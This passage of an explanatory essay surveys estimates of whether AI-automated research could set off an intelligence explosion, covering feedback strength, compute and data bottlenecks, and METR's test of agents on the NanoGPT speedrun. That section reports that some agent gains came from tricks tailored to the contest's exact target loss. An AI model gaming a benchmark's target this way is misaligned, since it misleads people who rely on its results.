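The effort response can also be estimated from what laboratories spend on running AI systems for research. If spending shares are used as proxies for elasticities, as in the OpenAI calculation, the effort response equals inference compute's share of research spending multiplied by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the current one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from earlier studies that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more inference compute.

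For the loop to sustain itself, inference would need to take about 51% of research spending at the top of that range and an impossible 103% at the bottom. No laboratory publishes the actual share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could be a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

The range of 15% to 30% combines two older studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that replacing people might not be enough. If AI systems did all the work of OpenAI's researchers and the researchers' third of the budget went to inference, the loop's strength would be at most about 0.65.

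### Naam's lower estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, gives a less favourable estimate. In September 2026, he wrote on the economist Noah Smith's blog that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. On the scale used here, that puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2.

Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56 falls short by a factor of only 1.8. If r is 1 and the capability response is 6.5, Naam's range implies that the 16 points raised research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. A fourfold uplift for staff would raise effort by about that much if labour has a weight of one third. Someone could therefore accept most of the Cunningham calibration and still reach Naam's range by allowing for fixed experimental compute.

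They disagree more about whether the effort response is growing or shrinking. In Smith's summary, Naam argues that because AI research has diminishing returns, each increase in capability should speed up research less than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has probably been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Both could be right about different periods, because the response could grow while AI systems take over more kinds of work and shrink once there is little left to take over.

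Naam's main evidence about current systems comes from OpenAI's records of how its models perform on internal research tasks. The models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the July results were no better than the average. Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on METR's benchmark tasks of about three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

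One objection to this comparison is that it plots unaided success against task length, while the condition depends on how much total research effort rises with capability. A model that needs a correction every 15 minutes can't work alone for a month, but it might still double what a good researcher gets done. A short task length also describes ability at one point in time, and the loop depends on a rate of change. Naam's observation that the July results were flat is more relevant because it concerns change over time, although flat results could also mean that staff were giving better models harder work.

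Naam's argument about large groups of agents has the same problem. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that running more agents in parallel helps them solve many problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder ones. He plots the number of agents against the difficulty of the problems they can solve, and finds very steep diminishing returns. But solving many ordinary problems faster is also research effort, which a chart of difficulty leaves out.

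The difficulty of the tasks AI can do would be the right measure of its contribution if progress depended on a few hard problems that only people can solve. Then a million agents doing the routine work would mostly be waiting for people. Testing this requires a model that separates which tasks AI can do from how much of each it does.

### The share of tasks and the efficiency of doing them

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates efficiency from capability. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

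Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of which matter to the result. AI does the share that its capability allows, and people do the rest. A parameter σ describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, no task can make up for another, so the scarcest task limits the result. His baseline is σ = 0.61.

Even if AI work were free and unlimited, the tasks that only people can do would cap research output. The table shows that cap as a multiple of what the same people could produce alone.

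| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 2× | 6× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 130,000× |

This is one way the effort response could strengthen as automation spreads. With σ = 0, increasing the share from 10% to 20% raises the ceiling by about 13%, while increasing it from 80% to 90% doubles the ceiling. The recent response could therefore be much stronger than the average over the past two years. For example, if the first 10 of the 16 ECI points had raised research effort by only 30%, and the last 6 had produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent response would be about 19%, which is above the threshold.

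A higher ceiling doesn't help unless there is enough AI labour to approach it. If AI becomes able to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work. If it becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, research stalls on the work that people still have to do. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

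capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

A very high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other.

To calculate the efficiency return, Tadepalli combines four estimates into a growth rate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. He divides this by the growth in laboratory staff, 0.86, to get 1.07. The estimate he considers most relevant measures how fast the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on difficult science questions has fallen. Used alone, it would raise the efficiency return to 1.36, but it covers only a few open models over a short period.

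Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so the capability return takes more steps to estimate. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its METR time horizon and none that are longer. He fits a curve to the times skilled people need for the longer METR tasks. On that curve, each time the horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46% of that growth to better software. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

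Acceleration occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, the ones in which both the capability return and the efficiency return exceed 1. In another 37%, only the capability return exceeds 1; in 7%, only the efficiency return does; and in the remaining 7%, neither does. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns that the 49% should not be read as a probability, because it depends on input ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

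Measuring research effort by staff alone also raises the efficiency return. In the OpenAI figures that include experimental compute, effort grows at 1.15 a year, which would lower the efficiency return to 0.80 and the capability return to about 2.6. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it tests only whether AI labour could replace human labour.

Naam's evidence bears most directly on the capability return. If real research is ten times harder than METR's tasks at every date, neither the time horizon's growth rate nor this return changes. But if the horizon on real research tasks has stopped growing, the capability return is zero. At Tadepalli's other baseline values, the horizon would have to double about every 15 months to keep the return above 1. At that rate, a 15-minute horizon would grow to only about 21 minutes in seven months, which could be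 hard to detect in a company's internal records.

The estimates of 0.56 and 1.07 are compatible because they describe different stages. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength from recent experience with AI assistants, whereas Tadepalli's condition describes what happens as automation continues. The loop could be too weak to outweigh diminishing returns now and become strong enough later.

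AI's contribution could also become strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute to almost nothing would almost double overall efficiency, but the gains would then stop. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however good the AI that rewrites it.

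### Several years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts after AI has taken over all the research at a company. It replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Compute stays fixed. The simulation then follows software progress and depends mainly on three parameters:

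| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2–32× | 8× |
| Return to research on fixed chips | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 10^6 to 10^16-fold | |

The initial speed-up is far below 900-fold because experiments still need compute and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Some of the evidence for the speed-up comes from a survey of five AI researchers, who estimated that such a workforce would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster.

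After the initial speed-up, each doubling of software takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p accounts for fixed compute and duplicated work. The simulation also lowers r by a fixed amount at every doubling, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

The starting value of r has a large effect on how long an acceleration lasts. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after software has covered one sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings, and progress slows from then on. If r starts at 2, it stays above 1 for half the distance.

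Suppose the model's inputs are near the middle of Forethought's ranges, with an initial eightfold speed-up, room for a 10^11-fold improvement, and p at 0.3. Software had been doubling every three months, so the speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. The doubling time falls to about 10 days after seven doublings, then rises to around 45 days by the end of the year. Software doubles about 24 times that year, compared with four times at the old pace, which amounts to about six years of software progress. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so this counts as three years of overall progress.

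In this example, the acceleration adds very little. The pace never rises more than about 14% above its starting level, and most of the result comes from the initial eightfold jump. A starting r above 1 mainly delays the slowdown.

Forethought's simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. Progress 30 times as fast for a year would need either enormous room for improvement or a new kind of AI research that the model doesn't cover. These figures are conservative in that compute would probably keep growing during that year.

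They also depend on the disputed value of r. If the example starts with an r of 0.32 instead, and p is set to 0.2 to match, software doubles about eight times in the first year. That is roughly one year of overall progress from software alone, and the pace is falling quickly by the end. The limit on software is even less certain. Forethought estimates part of it from the efficiency of human learning and the rest largely by guesswork, and says it has little confidence in the specific numbers.

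### How quickly the loop can turn

A loop strength above 1 means that progress accelerates, but it doesn't determine how fast capabilities eventually grow. Ord argues that this depends on what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go around the loop once. A laboratory has to find an improvement, test it and put it into a working system before that system can contribute to the next improvement. Most models leave out this delay and treat the process as continuous, as if every small gain started helping immediately.

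Suppose each generation takes three months and the factor of improvement doubles every time. The first generation makes the AI twice as capable, the second makes it four times as capable as the first did, and the next two improve it by factors of eight and sixteen. After a year it is 1,024 times as capable as at the start, and after two years about 69 billion times. This growth eventually exceeds any exponential, but capability stays finite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

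Suppose instead that each generation adds the same amount of capability but takes half as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes three, the third one and a half, and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into 12 months, so capability goes to infinity within a year even though each gain is modest. Ord proves that a result can become infinite in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

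This further weakens the link between acceleration and infinity that the Jones model and Tadepalli's model share. Once generations take time, acceleration normally doesn't lead to infinity. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, because better algorithms can shorten a training run but something will eventually set a minimum.

Software can double in less time than it takes to produce a new generation of models. In the example from Forethought's model, software doubles every 10 or 11 days at first. If a laboratory needs two months to train and test a new model, each generation would have to bring five or six doublings to maintain that average pace. Some improvements, such as better prompts or faster code for running an existing model, can be used sooner. Forethought's broad conclusion stayed the same when it simulated laboratories retraining models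 from scratch and using part of their software gains to shorten the training runs.

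## Could compute, data or training time stop the feedback?

If AI systems took over all the research at a laboratory, its workforce could grow enormously within months. It would still have roughly the same chips and training text, and the same number of days in a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people who now do research at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day.

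The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also assigns all of OpenAI's inference compute to research. A chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. But even with a much smaller workforce, there would be far less experimental compute per researcher than ever before.

### Ten times the researchers, the same compute

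Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no more experimental compute, and the two inputs count equally. If they are perfect substitutes, meaning each can fully replace the other, research effort is their average and rises to (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5 times its old level. If they are perfect complements, meaning every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to get anything done, the scarcer input limits effort. Effort would then not rise, because nine in ten researchers would have no compute to work with.

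Real research presumably falls somewhere in between. Economists measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute is fixed, adding researchers can raise effort without limit when σ is above 1 (compute and labour are substitutes), but the supply of compute caps effort when σ is below 1 (they are complements).

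| σ | Effort with 10× the researchers | Effort with 1,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5× | 500× | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | none |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The middle rows are hard to tell apart with ten times the researchers but differ greatly with a thousand times as many. Experience with modest changes in staffing is therefore weak evidence about what full automation would do.

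In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what each case implies for self-directed research on fixed chips. If σ is above 1, AI labour eventually dominates, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. If σ is 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1. In the OpenAI figures, this multiplication reduced 0.96 to 0.32. If σ is below 1, effort levels off, and progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion too.

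A compute bottleneck that caps research effort would rule out self-sustaining acceleration but still allow a very large one-off speed-up. Suppose an unlimited supply of AI labour raised a laboratory's effort straight to a ceiling of 32 times its earlier level. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the pace would rise eightfold, so a doubling of A that used to take 12 months would take six weeks. Each later doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the one before, and after six doublings, a little over two years later, the old pace would return. Algorithms would be 64 times as efficient by then, a gain that would have taken about 17 years without the extra labour.

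### What laboratories' purchases suggest

Most estimates of σ come from other parts of the economy, such as manufacturing, and may be a poor guide to AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu therefore collected headcounts, wages, training compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, one per company and year.

Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace staff with compute should respond by spending a larger share of its budget on compute. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it would buy hardly any more compute per employee, and staff would take up a growing share of its spending. The laboratories shifted their spending towards compute, and compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% fall in its relative price. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is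 therefore 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so the two look like strong substitutes.

The second version of the model changes what counts as an input. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that raw compute is useful only for running those experiments. The largest runs have grown so much that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. Under this assumption, laboratories spent a growing share of the same budgets on these experiments even as their price rose, which is what companies do when they can't manage without something. This version gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are perfect complements.

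The first version has better data. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation reversed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The second version has a more serious problem. Laboratories don't publish how much compute they use for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run depends on research compute divided by training compute, so their assumption holds that number constant at every company for a decade. The estimate of σ then depends entirely on how headcount changed with prices and contains almost no information about experiments. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed much over time.

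Both versions also rely on headcounts that include sales and operations staff, and on wages partly compiled from job postings. The study makes a good case that the answer depends on how large a useful experiment has to be, but it can't establish which of the two answers is right.

### How much compute goes to exploration

There is better evidence that final training runs use only a small part of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, based on reports of what the company told investors. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs of released models at 9.6% of that total. It makes the same calculation for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's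 R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, although MiniMax's figure would be about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain.

Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computation is smaller than their share of spending.

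Even so, companies evidently find it worthwhile to spend several dollars on exploration for each dollar spent on a final run. They made that choice when good researchers were scarce and expensive, and they might choose differently if researchers were almost free. On the face of it, though, the figures make compute look like a larger part of research than the earlier calculation from OpenAI's budget allowed. If all $4.5 billion outside the final runs counted as research, compute would outweigh the company's $700 million in salaries by more than six to one. Its weight would be about 0.87, and the return on fixed chips would fall from 0.32 to about 0.12. (This is an extreme case, because salaries leave out stock and some of the $4.5 billion went to other things.)

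### Cheaper experiments and better ones

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives the fullest reply to the objection that a fixed supply of compute would stop the feedback. Davidson argues that chips matter only because they run experiments, so if better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, the number of experiments the same chips can run grows along with the AI workforce.

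AI researchers could also choose and run experiments more efficiently, or look for improvements that need few experiments. If there are several routes to better AI, the feedback could continue as long as one of them avoids the bottleneck.

Davidson also doubts that the economic estimates fit AI research, because they measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee.

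He then uses the ceiling to check σ. The economic estimates he cites imply that unlimited AI labour could speed up progress by at most 2 to 100 times. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, so he puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, the bottleneck makes little difference until AI labour has grown roughly 100,000-fold.

This check is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that compute and labour have equal weight. If compute's weight is 0.67, as in the OpenAI calculation, a σ of 0.83 gives a speed-up ceiling of only about 7-fold. With that weight, a 30-fold speed-up is possible only if σ is at least about 0.89. The intuition about the ceiling comes partly from conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has seen anything close to the situation it describes. Davidson himself is cautious, giving a 10–40% chance that effective training compute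 could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### If experiments have to be large

The argument that better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs fails if a useful experiment has to take some fixed fraction of the compute in a frontier run. Suppose a laboratory has nine times as much compute for research as for its final run, and each useful experiment takes 1% of the compute in a final run. It can run 900 experiments. If A doubles, both the experimental models and the final model get better, but 1% of the final run is still the same amount of compute, so the laboratory can still run only 900 experiments.

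Choosing experiments better would still help, up to a point. If one in twenty of today's experiments leads to an improvement, perfect judgement about which to run would produce 20 times as many improvements from the same number of experiments. After that, the laboratory would face increasingly difficult problems with a fixed number of experiments. The 20-fold limit applies to choosing among a given set of ideas, and is looser if better ideas also lead to bigger improvements.

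For the feedback to continue, researchers would have to learn from experiments that are smaller and smaller relative to frontier training runs. For the number of experiments to double whenever A doubles, the size each one needs must halve. After ten doublings, an experiment that once needed 1% of a frontier run would have to work with 0.001%. Chan and colleagues point out that scaling laws already allow some extrapolation from very small runs, though this is easier for a familiar method than for a new one.

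Davidson's best evidence is that algorithmic progress apparently didn't slow over a ten-year period in which the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell considerably. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Progress should have slowed if those experiments had been essential, so this counts strongly against the view that each improvement needs a fixed number of them. It is weaker evidence that a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could sustain progress, because research staff and total compute both grew quickly over the same period, and larger runs made some methods more valuable.

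Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. They are unsure whether experiments need this.

### Training runs take months

Time is a separate limit, because a laboratory with unlimited chips would still have to wait for some results. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important example, since a run can take three months or more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days.

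If each training run takes 90 days, a company can train at most four successive generations in a year. But if each generation brought as much progress as a year used to, the company would still make four years' worth of progress in a year.

Better algorithms can also shorten training runs, but any gain used to save time can't also be used to improve the model. If A doubles, a laboratory can train an equally good model in 45 days or a better one in 90. If it uses the whole gain to save time, each generation arrives sooner but is no better at research than the last.

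The strongest reply is that a company can keep improving one model through further post-training instead of starting again each time, and can put each version to work on research before the next full training run is finished. This seems likely to remove much of the delay. But if the largest gains need a new model trained from scratch, the work between full runs has to wait for that model, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how serious that delay would be.

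### Scarce data and automatic checking

Cunningham and colleagues add data to their model as an input to capabilities, alongside training compute and algorithms. If the supply of good data stopped growing, better algorithms would then improve capabilities less and less, even if research itself went well.

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, on current trends, text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Human experts may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are.

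Data need not become a bottleneck if new methods let models learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2024 study of 231 language models as evidence that most algorithmic progress is of this kind. But the study couldn't separate better use of data from better data, so some of the progress it measured may have come from better data.

The stronger reply is that models can learn from their own attempts wherever a computer can check the result, as they already do in mathematics and programming. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an AI system can change a training method, run it and measure the result. In biology it would often have to wait for a slow, noisy or expensive experiment.

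This at least partly replaces the data limit with a compute limit, because the attempts and the checks both run on chips. The largest gains in AI research may also show up only in large experiments. And a measurable result isn't always the right one to learn from. An AI system that trains on whether a small model's score went up will get better at improving small models, but those improvements may not carry over to large ones.

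### The tasks that remain

AI might also become excellent at most research tasks but stay poor at a few. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing, could be one of these. Citing Charles Jones, whose growth model underlies most of these forecasts, they say the remaining human work could then limit the pace of research. If the compute for running AI grows much faster than the human labour needed alongside it, each further increase in compute adds less to research.

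Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people have to spend five of them deciding what to try and whether to believe the results. If AI does the other 95 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days. If AI becomes ten times faster again, the project takes about six days, and another tenfold speedup saves less than a day. However fast AI becomes, the project can't take less than five days, so it never speeds up by more than a factor of 20.

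The next substantial gain comes from automating part of those five days. The value of further progress therefore depends on the hardest remaining tasks, and a forecast based on how well AI does the average task could be far too optimistic.

Jones also supplied part of a reply with his 2003 hypothesis, described by Forethought, about why labour and capital seem easier to substitute over long periods than over short ones. A company that gains many more workers has too few machines for them at first, but over time people invent production methods that suit the new balance. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers might likewise reorganise its work to depend less on whatever remained scarce. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could do this in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if the laboratory has to experiment to find the best way of working, but there is no particular reason why it should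 take decades.

The number of tasks that still need humans may keep shrinking. If the human share of the work halved every year, the limit on how much automation can speed up the work would double every year. The capability return in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures whether the share shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues conclude that difficult tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

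### Chips bought with the proceeds

The discussion so far assumes a fixed supply of chips to isolate the effect of software, but the supply is growing fast. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its 2026 commitments for compute of all kinds come to about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to a later Epoch AI analysis.

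*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research speeds up research in others. Better software, for example, speeds up research on chips, and better chips speed up research on software. Automation also raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

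Software and chips can produce growing gains together even if neither could alone. Suppose, as a toy example, that a 1% improvement in either field leads to a further 0.6% improvement in that field and 0.5% in the other. If only software can improve, the gains shrink from 1% to 0.6% to 0.36% and eventually die away. If both improve by 1%, each then gains 0.6% from itself and 0.5% from the other, or 1.1% in total. The next round brings 1.21%, and the gains keep growing, even though diminishing returns in each field are as severe as before.

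In their simulation, fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years, in the mathematical sense that quantities such as output and AI research labour go to infinity in finite time. They describe the simulation as simple and calibrated it to trends in AI progress, so it depends on some of the same disputed growth rates as the estimates of r.

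The six-year figure also assumes that AI has already fully automated software research, which is the hardest step, and doesn't estimate when or whether that will happen. It doesn't show that software could accelerate on its own, because the other sectors and the economy contribute to the acceleration. With bottlenecks, the result holds only if the automation of further tasks advances fast enough, which is disputed.

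The feedback loops that relieve the shortage of compute are probably stronger than the software loop, but slower. Forethought puts the probability that automated research would be enough to sustain acceleration at about 50% through software alone, about 65% through better chip technology alone, and about 80% through producing more chips alone. New software can be used almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years to manufacture and build. A software acceleration could therefore run short of compute and slow down for some years before new chips allowed it to speed up again.

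### The case that the limits might give way

Chan and colleagues make the most prominent recent case that these frictions might not be enough to stop the feedback. Their September 2026 paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They call the evidence preliminary, sometimes mixed and sometimes indirect, but conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion, meaning years of advances within months or less. The group isn't fully independent of the work it relies on. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, for instance, also co-wrote the paper on several sectors, which is the main evidence on tasks that are hard to automate.

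For diminishing returns, the paper uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the averages of λ and β across the fields, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half.

The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, as the paper states. It also uses a λ of 1.4, so twice as many researchers would make more than twice as much progress at any one time. Most of the literature assumes they would make less than twice as much. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold increase takes about three years.

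A fixed supply of chips matters more than data or training time, since Ho and Whitfill's correction brings all three estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues accept that rapid growth in compute may have made past estimates too high, though they think gains from post-training and cheaper experiments could have the opposite effect. Their calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the immediate jump in pace that a workforce of millions might bring.

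They cite Cunningham and colleagues' estimate and also think that AI's contribution is still too weak to set off an intelligence explosion. To find out how much the limits matter, they propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much each company in their data spent on experiments.

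## Do AI systems keep finding improvements when they do the research themselves?

Developers now let AI systems run whole research projects with little human help, so researchers can measure whether the systems' gains shrink as they keep working. A good test has a fixed goal, a full account of what the work cost, people working on the same problem for comparison, and a curve that relates gains to spending. Without the curve, it is hard to judge returns from a high score. For example, two systems might each spend $10,000 and make a program 10% faster. If one gained 9% from its first $1,000 and the other gained about 1% from every $1,000, only the second seems likely to gain much from another $10,000.

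Luck can also distort the curve. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a long task with tools such as a code editor, usually keeps its best result, so its recorded score can never fall. If each measurement has some random error, an agent that keeps trying will appear to improve even if none of its changes make a difference. Someone has to remeasure the best version many times to find out how much of the gain is real.

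### What agents gained from $10,000

METR (2026) ran the closest test to this design. It compares agents with people by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget and people above it. The measure only makes sense if agents improve faster at first and then slow down more than people do, a pattern that also appeared in earlier benchmarks.

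METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. The model has 124 million parameters and the hardware is always eight Nvidia H100 chips, but contestants can change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate what the human improvements cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model judge how much work went into every record. The interviews implied about 14 hours of labour for each 1% cut in training time. The language model's estimates implied about 16, after METR corrected them for being too low. At $150 an hour, a 1% cut costs roughly $2,500.

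METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for chips and model use over five days. The models started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The other four made real gains. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have cut it by about 4%.

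For the newer models, gains rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 brought about as much improvement as going from $2,500 to $5,000. The agents spent much of that money adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them different values for the same few quantities, whereas people more often changed the model's design or how the code used the hardware. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks tailored to the contest's exact target loss, such as freezing part of the model once it had almost reached that target.

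In the later part of the contest, people cut training time from three minutes to one and a half, and the labour needed for each 1% cut stayed about the same. In the Jones model, this means that β was close to zero. On this problem, returns were roughly constant for human-led research and diminished steeply for self-directed research, the reverse of the popular claim. METR doubts that the human rate would hold over a wider range, and its effort estimates are rough. The comparison is also between one agent working for five days and a community of 38 contributors who brought different ideas at different times, and one person working alone might have stalled too.

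The horizons in dollars depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost of human work from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon 27 times as long. The true cost is probably above $2,500, because METR's figure leaves out background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. METR counted about 1,650 hours for all contributors over the whole contest. The agents' gains are small, at 1% to 1.5%, and don't depend on the assumed cost.

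The agents may have had fewer improvements left to find, because the March record already included some that AI had contributed. They could also have had an unfair advantage if they remembered later records from their training data. METR discarded an earlier set of runs for that reason, but found no sign of such recall in the runs that started from the March record. In an earlier note on the contest, METR (2026) warns that training a model this small is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion parameters.

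### Picking the apples within reach

A few months before these results, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explained why agents might behave this way. They compare an agent to a robot that picks low apples faster and more cheaply than a person can but cannot reach the high ones. If agents can find only a share s of all possible improvements, the proportion still unfound is

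remaining = s × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − s) × e^(−px)

Here x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and p and q are the rates at which people and agents find the improvements within their reach. (Cunningham and Shetty write the share as λ, which has nothing to do with the λ in the Jones model.)

In the table's illustrative example, agents can find 40% of improvements, and they find those five times as fast per dollar as people do (p = 0.1, q = 0.5).

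| Units of spending | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 18% | 25% |
| 4 | 33% | 35% |
| 10 | 63% | 40% |
| 20 | 86% | 40% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about 4.4 units. Running the agents again adds little, since the first 4 units of spending yield 35% of the improvements and the next 4 yield less than 5% more. A laboratory that wanted the most progress for its money would stop running the agents after about 2 units, well before the horizon, because beyond that point a dollar spent on people yields more than a dollar spent on agents.

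When people resume work, they find the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar as they did before the agents arrived. The agents have therefore produced a one-off gain, and the next model produces another because it can find improvements they could not. Frequent releases could make these jumps look like smooth progress.

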